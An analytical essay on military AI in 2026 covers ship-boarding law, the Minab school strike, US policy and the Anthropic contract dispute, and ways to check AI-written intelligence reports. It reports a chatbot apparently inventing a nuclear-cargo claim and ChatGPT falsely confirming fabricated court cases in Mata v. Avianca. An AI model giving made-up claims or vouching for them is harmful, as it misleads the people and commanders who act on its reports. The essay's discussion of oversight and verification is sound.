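A different body of law governs boardings. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is normally under the sole authority of its flag state, the country that registered it. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts this rule as customary law. A navy therefore needs consent to board unless one of a few exceptions applies.

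| Legal basis | What it requires | What a report of nuclear cargo would add |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agreement of the flag state | A reason to ask |
| Peacetime right of visit | Reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, or a missing or disguised nationality | Nothing, because nuclear cargo is not one of the grounds |
| UN sanctions on Iran | Reasonable grounds to believe the ship carries banned goods, and on the high seas also the flag state's consent | The grounds, but not the consent |
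| Belligerent visit and search | An armed conflict, and reasonable grounds to suspect that a neutral ship is liable to capture | Possibly all the grounds needed |

CNN did not report which flag the ship flew, and the flag determines whose consent the United States would have needed to board it. Many Chinese-owned ships sail under the flags of Panama or Liberia. Both countries have agreements with the United States that speed up consent to board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. China has no such agreement, so the United States would have had to ask China before boarding a Chinese-flagged ship, as it did over the Yinhe in 1993. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025 over Chinese and Russian objections, so China would be unlikely to consent to a boarding under them.

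If the ship was bound for Iran, the laws of naval warfare were the most likely legal basis for boarding it without consent. A state at war may stop and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it reasonably suspects them of carrying contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that could help its war effort. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial restatement of the law by lawyers and naval experts, sets out the conditions. No official has said which legal basis the planners had in mind, or whether they had chosen one.

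Reasonable suspicion is a much lower standard than doing everything feasible to verify. This makes sense because a search is itself a way of verifying, but it also means that a false report can more easily justify a boarding than a strike. An officer who received the cargo report in its ordinary format could reasonably have suspected the ship. But if the chatbot had made up the claim, the command as a whole had no reasonable grounds for suspicion, because there was no evidence for it. International law usually holds a state responsible for the combined actions of its officials, so China would have had a strong complaint even if every officer on the boarding team had acted in good faith.

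The lower standard can also lead to violence. According to the San Remo Manual, a warship may attack a neutral merchant ship that it reasonably believes is carrying contraband if the ship clearly refuses to stop after a warning or clearly resists a search. A captain with an innocent cargo might refuse because he thinks the boarding is illegal. An analyst's mistaken report of contraband may then provide the reasonable belief needed to justify firing on the ship.

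### What Washington changed in 2026

On 9 January Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. In June Trump went further, replacing Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

In the memorandum, the administration argues against adding barriers to military AI. It blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and made the military dependent on single suppliers, while rivals built military AI with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise, and that commanders remain accountable at every level. On this view, the law and the chain of command already provide the control that critics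 want from new rules.

Part of this argument is strong. AI improves so quickly that a long approval process meant to prevent errors can leave analysts with an outdated model that makes more of them. The ship case also suggests that the existing sourcing rules would have been adequate if the analyst had followed them, and a busy analyst might have skipped an additional form too.

But avoiding delay does not justify rescinding everything that the administration rescinded. A warning that AI wrote a report takes one sentence and does not hold up the purchase of a model. The new memorandum requires testing and validation but leaves the details to later documents. It gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for national security systems and 120 days to propose standard testing methods. It also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may never learn whether the annex keeps a labelling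 rule.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights. The revocation cannot have caused the strike on the school, which happened more than three months earlier, and it probably came after the near-boarding too. At most, it removed a rule that had already failed to prevent one such report.

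KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a review by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI in 2021, including verification and real-time monitoring, but in a memo rather than a binding instruction. The GAO questioned one official from each of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the tool once it was in use.

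Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The division that manages education on the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Even the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost most of its workforce, although the law requires the Pentagon to have it, as the Democratic lawmakers Crow and Warren point out in a letter to Hegseth.

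### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was then being used with Maven. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with measures, including the supply-chain-risk label, that Liang calls unprecedented for a prominent US technology firm. The Decoder describes the limit on autonomous weapons more broadly, as a bar on lethal strikes. Liang's version is more plausible because Claude was in use during the bombing of Iran.

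The government holds that elected leaders and the chain of command, not suppliers, decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said his agency would not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology. Under the June memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. The practical worry is that people could die if a model refuses a request in the middle of an operation.

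Anthropic wanted to keep both limits in its contract. The argument for such limits is that a contract allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the directive that governs them is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. A developer may also know more than its customer about where a model is unreliable. But a private contract then decides a question of public policy, and another supplier may agree to different terms.

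The president also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Common Dreams, said the order raised serious concerns about whether national security decisions were based on careful analysis or politics.

Neither of the two disputed limits would have prevented the errors of 2026. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo is not operating an autonomous weapon, and officers approved the strike on the school.

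### What Congress has asked for

Days after CNN's story about the ship, Warner and his fellow Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to both cases, fuller publication of the findings, and a search for other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting that officials had not disclosed. They also criticised the revocation of Biden's memorandum and a "Move Fast and Break Things" approach. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* quotes the letter at length.

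The letter's request to look for undisclosed failures may be its most valuable, because the public hears only about errors that someone leaks. Other parts go beyond the evidence. The letter refers to public reports that targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", although only one of CNN's sources described a pattern of such errors. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. The senators also want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence, which no standard has achieved for human errors.

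The midterm elections gave the senators more power to press these questions. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. As chairman he could call hearings on these questions, which he could not do when he raised them in September.

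Reed and Coons had already introduced a bill on military AI in June, and the Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to Liang, the draft would require AI systems to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, let operators intervene and stop the system, and comply with international law. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The aborted boarding would clearly belong in that record if the final text covers chatbots that only inform people. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

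The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The two chambers were still negotiating in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, so the AI provisions may change or be dropped.

### British and NATO rules

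Other governments use similar language about human control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several versions. British defence policy (JSP 936) requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" at UN talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia did not join them.

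Scope is a more important difference than wording. JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence and NATO's principles apply to military AI in general, so both cover a chatbot that the US weapons directive excludes. Under one NATO principle, people should be able to understand AI applications and review their sources and procedures. An analyst who followed it would have had to show where the cargo claim came from. However, the principles do not bind NATO members as a treaty would, and the United States has endorsed them too.

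Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, so its forces have a treaty obligation to do everything feasible to verify a target. When it joined, it declared that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. British commanders could therefore have argued that they lacked time or resources, much as American ones can. But they would have found it harder to rely on good faith alone, because compliance with the treaty depends on what they did to verify the target as well as what they believed.

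## Checks between an AI output and an operation

Suppose a navy is watching 5,000 ships, five of which carry illicit cargo. (The numbers in this example are invented.) An AI tool flags 95 percent of the smugglers and only 2 percent of the other 4,995 ships. On average, it flags about 100 innocent ships and 4.75 smugglers, so only 4.5 percent of its roughly 105 flags are right.

Analysts then examine every flagged ship, using evidence the tool did not have, such as satellite images of the loading. They judge 90 percent of the smuggling ships and 5 percent of the innocent ones to be suspect. A second team, using another kind of evidence, achieves the same rates.

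| Stage | Smugglers left | Innocent ships left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the tool | 4.75 | 99.9 | 4.5% |
| After one check | 4.3 | 5.0 | 46% |
| After two checks | 3.8 | 0.25 | 94% |

Two good checks turn a list made up almost entirely of innocent ships into one with very few. But each check also clears some guilty ships, so the navy catches an average of only 3.8 of the five smugglers.

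As in the calculation for the Kabul strike, each check multiplies the odds that a flagged ship is a smuggler. Here the factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. A reviewer who reads only the tool's summary raises the odds far less, because the summaries of smugglers and innocent ships look much alike. If he passes 98 percent of the smugglers and 96 percent of the innocent ships, he multiplies the odds by 1.02, and the share of correct flags rises from 4.5 to 4.6 percent. The next reader may still see his signature on the file and assume that he checked the flag independently.

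### Checks that share an error

The second team's review multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 18 only if its mistakes are independent of the first team's. Suppose both teams relied on records copied from the same forged manifest, and the second team wrongly confirmed the flags on half of the innocent ships that had fooled the first. About 2.5 innocent ships would remain flagged instead of 0.25, and only 61 percent of the flags would be correct.

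Using separate people does not guarantee independence. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version through a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

US targeting has a shared source of this kind, so the no-strike list is not a fully separate check on the target list. According to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's doctrine describes one database, the MIDB, as the national source for both lists. If the database records a school as a naval facility, the same mistake can put the building on the target list and keep it off the no-strike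 list. After an analyst noted changes at the Minab building in 2019, staff reviewed it several more times, but nobody updated the database.

A second language model can read every report in seconds. It is useful for the narrow job of comparing each sentence with the passage it cites and flagging sentences the passage does not support. It would have had a fair chance of catching an invented claim about the Chinese ship's cargo.

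Language models learn from much the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how well one can check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A checker that reads the passages the first model retrieved also relies on any forgeries among them. If a checker passed 95 percent of true reports and 60 percent of false ones (hypothetical figures), its approval would multiply the odds that a report is true by only about 1.6.

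The weakest way to check an AI output with AI is to ask the same model whether it is correct. An American lawyer did this in 2023, in Mata v. Avianca. ChatGPT had given him court decisions that did not exist, and when he asked whether one of them was real, it answered that it was. He then relied on them in court. An intelligence office could do better by giving a different developer's model the original documents and a neutral question, without showing it the first model's answer. Agreement between the two models would still be weaker evidence than a photograph.

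### How sure a commander needs to be

Whether 46 or 94 percent is enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a report is right, B the benefit of acting on a true report, and C the cost of acting on a false one. The expected gain from acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is above zero only when

p > C ÷ (B + C).

If a wrongful boarding does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90 percent. The navy should then board after two checks but not after one. Boarding every ship left after one check would produce a net loss of about 41 times B, while boarding every ship left after two would produce a net gain of 1.6 times B. A third independent check would raise the gain to about 3.4 times B. A fourth would lower it to 3.1 times B, because hardly any innocent ships would remain and the check would mostly release smugglers.

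B should include only what the navy gains by boarding now instead of taking the best alternative, such as following the ship while analysts reread the manifest. If the ship is two days from port, boarding it two hours earlier gains very little, even if the cargo is dangerous. Officers can easily overestimate B by counting the whole benefit of stopping the cargo. When the reported cargo is nuclear, that benefit may seem a hundred times greater than the harm of a mistake, which lowers the threshold to 1 percent, and almost any rumour would then justify a boarding.

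In Minab, hitting a low-priority building on the first day instead of a week later had little benefit, and the harm from being wrong was enormous. If the harm (C) is 99 times the benefit (B), the threshold is 99 percent. A mistaken customs search in the next port, with the flag state's consent, might do a thirtieth as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then about 3 percent, so even an unchecked AI flag would justify asking for a search.

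Nobody can measure deaths and diplomatic damage in the same unit, so a commander has to estimate the ratio between them. Writing the estimate down lets two officers who disagree about a boarding see whether they disagree about the evidence or the stakes.

### Checks on the intelligence report

A CNN source quoted by Hindustan Times said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties. Several ordinary procedures could provide some of that guidance, although few have been tried on military reports written with AI.

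The first check is provenance for every claim. Each important sentence would include a link to its source, along with the date of the evidence and the name of any tool that processed it. This information would stay attached when someone copied the sentence into another document. In the ship case, a reader following the link would have found a manifest line, an intercept or no source at all. In the school case, the date of the evidence would have appeared beside the words "Revolutionary Guard".

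The Avianca case is decent evidence that checking citations works when somebody has a reason to do it. The airline's lawyers looked for the cited decisions and could not find them. In a headquarters where everyone wants the operation to go ahead, nobody has the same incentive, and the experiments on citations suggest that links nobody opens mainly increase trust. A supervisor can guard against this by opening a random sample of links each week and recording how many support the sentences that cite them.

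Labeling AI use takes much less work. The label should specify what the model did, because using a model to put an analyst's finding into the standard format is less worrying than using it to produce the finding. In the ship case, a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that the analyst had not opened the intercepts would probably have prompted questions before aircraft took off.

There is little direct evidence on whether labels disclosing AI use work. Readers may stop noticing them once almost every report carries one. Doctors already do this with drug safety alerts, overriding between 49 and 96 percent of them in the studies reviewed by van der Sijs and colleagues in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006). Analysts may also hide their use of AI if a label brings extra scrutiny. An entry added automatically from the chatbot's log would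 be harder to leave out.

A reviewer can also read the sources before the summary. He receives the manifest, the intercepts and a neutral question ("What is this ship carrying?"), and writes his answer before he sees the report. This check would probably have exposed the cargo claim as false, whether the chatbot invented it or misread a line.

Fingerprint examiners learned the value of this order from a mistake. In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more examiners who knew of the first match confirmed it, as did an expert appointed by the court, before Spanish police traced the print to another man. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had called a match years before, but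 said the prints were from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their answer. The sample was tiny, but the result agrees with the larger experiments in which people who answered first were less likely to follow bad advice.

A hurried reviewer will open the summary first because it is shorter. Software can withhold the summary until he has typed an answer, although some reviewers will then type "unclear" to unlock it. An office can spot them by counting how often each reviewer types "unclear".

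The main source on the school in Minab was wrong, so reading the sources first would not have saved it. Catching the error required an independent second source, with evidence collected in a different way. A recent photograph or the school's own website would do for a building, and a port's crane records might do for a ship. The Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts hope for an automated check that compares targets with public maps such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. A crude check of this kind could have been enough to save the school.

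Public sources can also introduce errors. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous X account that misidentified a quarry in Yemen as an underground Houthi base. Days later, the United States allegedly struck the quarry and killed eight people. Central Command denies that it bombed the site because of the posts, and the timing alone does not prove that it did. But to an analyst who already had a weak report about the quarry, the posts would have looked like confirmation.

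Two documents can share one origin, so the writer has to trace where each one came from before counting it as a second source. Sometimes there is only one source, especially for hidden cargo. The report should then say so, and the commander can decide whether one source meets the threshold.

### Old records and tired reviewers

According to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed warnings that the Iranian target data was old. A hard stop is more difficult to bypass than a warning. If the newest evidence about a site is older than a set limit, the software keeps the site off the strike list until someone adds newer evidence.

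In medicine, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom et al., 2010) tested a near-absolute block on ordering two drugs that are dangerous together. Doctors facing the block gave up the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent under the usual procedure. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. A hard stop therefore changes behaviour more than a warning does, but it also stops some actions that should go ahead.

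An age limit on military target records would also take a lot of work to meet. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US staff began updating several thousand old target records there, and the Los Angeles Times reports that they needed more than a year for the critical information. A strict limit just before the Iran war would have removed many sites from the plan. These problems are reasons to refresh records continuously and to let a senior officer waive the limit for a missile launcher that threatens troops, but they don't justify bombing an unchecked building beside a playground.

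A record's age has to be counted from the date of its evidence. If it were counted from the last review, the repeated reviews of the Minab building would have kept resetting it while the description stayed wrong. Waivers can also become routine, as the senior officer's approval of old records apparently did. A waiver takes more effort to sign if it must name the officer and give a reason specific to the site, and inspectors could use a sudden rise in the monthly number of waivers to decide where to look.

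Review should also depend on the stakes, because nobody can give every chatbot answer two independent checks. An analyst's private notes may need none, and a decision to track a ship may need one. An armed boarding or a strike near homes should require at least two, and a civilian-harm specialist should also review the strike. The threshold formula gives a reason for these levels, since C rises much faster than B as the consequences get worse.

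Current US doctrine leaves many of these checks to the commander, who may skip target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets in some form before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process. If the official is right, a rule requiring vetting on the first day would not burden a careful commander.

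Making a check compulsory does not guarantee that it works. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals adopted a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists, even though the hospitals reported using them almost every time. Surgery in Ontario may already have been safe enough to leave little room for improvement, or staff may have ticked the boxes without having the discussions the checklist called for. Any form attached to a target folder also risks being filled in without the discussions it is meant to prompt.

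A limit on targets per reviewer addresses the lack of time for review. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and that mistakes will follow. US cancer screening rules allow a technician to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours and forbid laboratories from treating that maximum as a performance target. Commanders would need the same prohibition, because otherwise a limit of, say, 30 targets a shift would soon become a quota.

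Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are not tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. A reviewer who has approved 400 correctly labelled barracks is in a similar position when the next building labelled as barracks is a school.

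Airports project false images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage so that screeners regularly find something. A headquarters could similarly add records of known schools and clinics, mislabelled as military, to its reviewers' queue and remove them before any strike. It would learn what share of false targets its reviewers catch. The test records would need strict controls, since one left in by mistake could make a school or clinic a real target.

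A cap also requires enough reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts, according to The Decoder. With too few reviewers, commanders under a cap would have to strike fewer targets a day and would face strong pressure to suspend it.

### Testing before use and records afterwards

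A realistic test covers the people as well as the software. Before the war, Central Command could have given its staff a thousand target records in Maven, including twenty outdated ones, and counted how many of the twenty they missed. This would probably have shown that some staff expected the program to detect old data. Feldstein warned that because machines now do so much of the work of combining intelligence, "it is easy for design flaws to lead to outsized problems".

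Tests lose their value when the supplier chooses the examples or when the tested version has been replaced. Chatbots can change within weeks, so last year's certificate may describe a different model. A smaller test that staff repeat after every update is more useful than a large one they run once.

Logs let investigators find the cause of a first mistake, though they do not prevent it. A log should record the prompt, the retrieved passages, the model version and who opened which source. In the Minab case, The Free Press Journal reported that investigators examined computer logs, messages and imagery and found that staff had remained highly confident that the site was military.

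In earlier campaigns, the military apparently did not keep basic records of AI use. A senior official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without these records, nobody can compare strikes that used AI with those that did not.

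The Intercept's investigation of US strikes in Somalia concluded that establishing AI's role was "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog post that summarises the investigation, gives figures for the two years before and after Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum count of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, or from 0.39 to 0.52 deaths per strike. But President Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and looser rules could explain the whole rise.

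Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, considers this kind of follow-up more important than the choice between human and machine. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can repeat that error faster. "The biggest risk", he told O'Connor, is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He is probably right about learning over several years, but a check after a mistaken strike cannot protect the people it has already hit.

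Incident reports apply the same idea to near misses, which are more common than disasters and allow people to learn with less harm. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots and controllers report their own mistakes. Aviation regulators usually waive penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. An analyst who catches a false chatbot claim in his own draft has little reason to mention it unless he has similar protection. The source who told CNN that there had been other hallucinations gave no numbers, and a similar reporting system for analysts could provide some.

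A report must also reach someone responsible for acting on it. The analyst's 2019 note was in effect an incident report about the Minab record, but it stayed in a system that did not feed the targeting database. Every report therefore needs a named recipient and a deadline for a reply.

Hudson (2026) proposes a stricter check in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, arguing for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Independent auditors would have less reason to protect themselves than the command that ordered the strike. But pausing the whole system in wartime would give commanders a strong motive to deny civilian harm and an enemy a motive to invent it. A pause limited to targets with the same weakness, such as fixed sites with no recent image, would be easier to defend and would still have covered most of the danger after Minab.

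### The tools added after Minab

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They are meant to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by The Free Press Journal. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, some of which help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

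The most promising change may be that the software can now check targets for problems before anyone suspects one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes an earlier practice in which reviewers who noticed an anomaly sent the target to image-analysis software that compares satellite pictures over time. A reviewer who noticed nothing had no reason to request the comparison. Running it on every fixed site would have flagged the new walls and the football pitch in Minab, if someone had supplied recent images.

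That condition matters because a program that rereads the same old record will find it consistent. The added open-source material is therefore a better check than the rereading. The Yeshiva World notes that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an officer removes a school from today's list but nobody changes the database, the building may return as a candidate target in the next war. The 2019 note failed for much the same reason.

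Staff may also rely on the new function too much. In February some of them wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and now they have reason to expect it. This makes them more likely to make the errors of omission that Skitka's students made. If officers stop looking at images because Maven hasn't flagged them, the hardest stale records to detect could get less human attention than before, even if Maven catches many others.

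Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a test of these functions. A useful test would measure the share of mislabelled civilian sites they flag and the number of false alarms for each correct flag. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries seldom get features for preventing civilian harm because they seldom ask for them. The changes since Minab suggest that developers can supply such features fairly quickly once a customer asks.

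### What the checks cost in time

The best objection to these checks is that a target such as a missile launcher may move while an officer reads the sources. Some decisions leave almost no time for checking, but neither of the 2026 failures was clearly such a case.

| Time available | Example | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes | An aircraft or missile approaching a ship | Testing and narrow criteria beforehand, one contrary indicator on the screen, a log |
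| Hours | A suspect ship at sea | A reader who starts with the sources, a second source, a call to the flag state |
| Days or longer | A fixed building | All of them, including a recent image and a civilian-harm review |

When only minutes are available, most checks must happen in advance. Engineers can test the software on friendly aircraft and airliners, and designers can display the fact most likely to prove the label wrong, as the Navy learned to do with altitude. Air Force Times reports that even under this time pressure, the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final strike decision to a person.

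A ship at 15 knots travels 30 nautical miles in two hours, and aircraft can follow it while analysts read the manifest. Officials eventually examined the report about the Chinese ship more closely, so the check was evidently possible. If planners had made it the first step, analysts could have done it while the boarding team collected its equipment, without delaying a justified boarding. A two-hour delay might matter, however, if a ship were about to enter port.

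The objection is weakest for fixed sites. Reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Semafor reports, and the building in Minab had already been in US records for years. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as acting in an emergency, especially when a government starts the operation by choice. A UN investigation concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, according to The Free Press Journal. The White House rejected that finding, Zee News reports.

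The wish to hit Iran's forces before they could respond was hardly a reason to rush strikes on the least urgent sites on the list. By July, the commander of US forces in the region was reportedly telling Washington that the designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor. If so, the command could have left a few hundred unverified buildings for the second week. Staff can also check fixed sites in peacetime, when spending an extra day on a photograph does not delay an operation.
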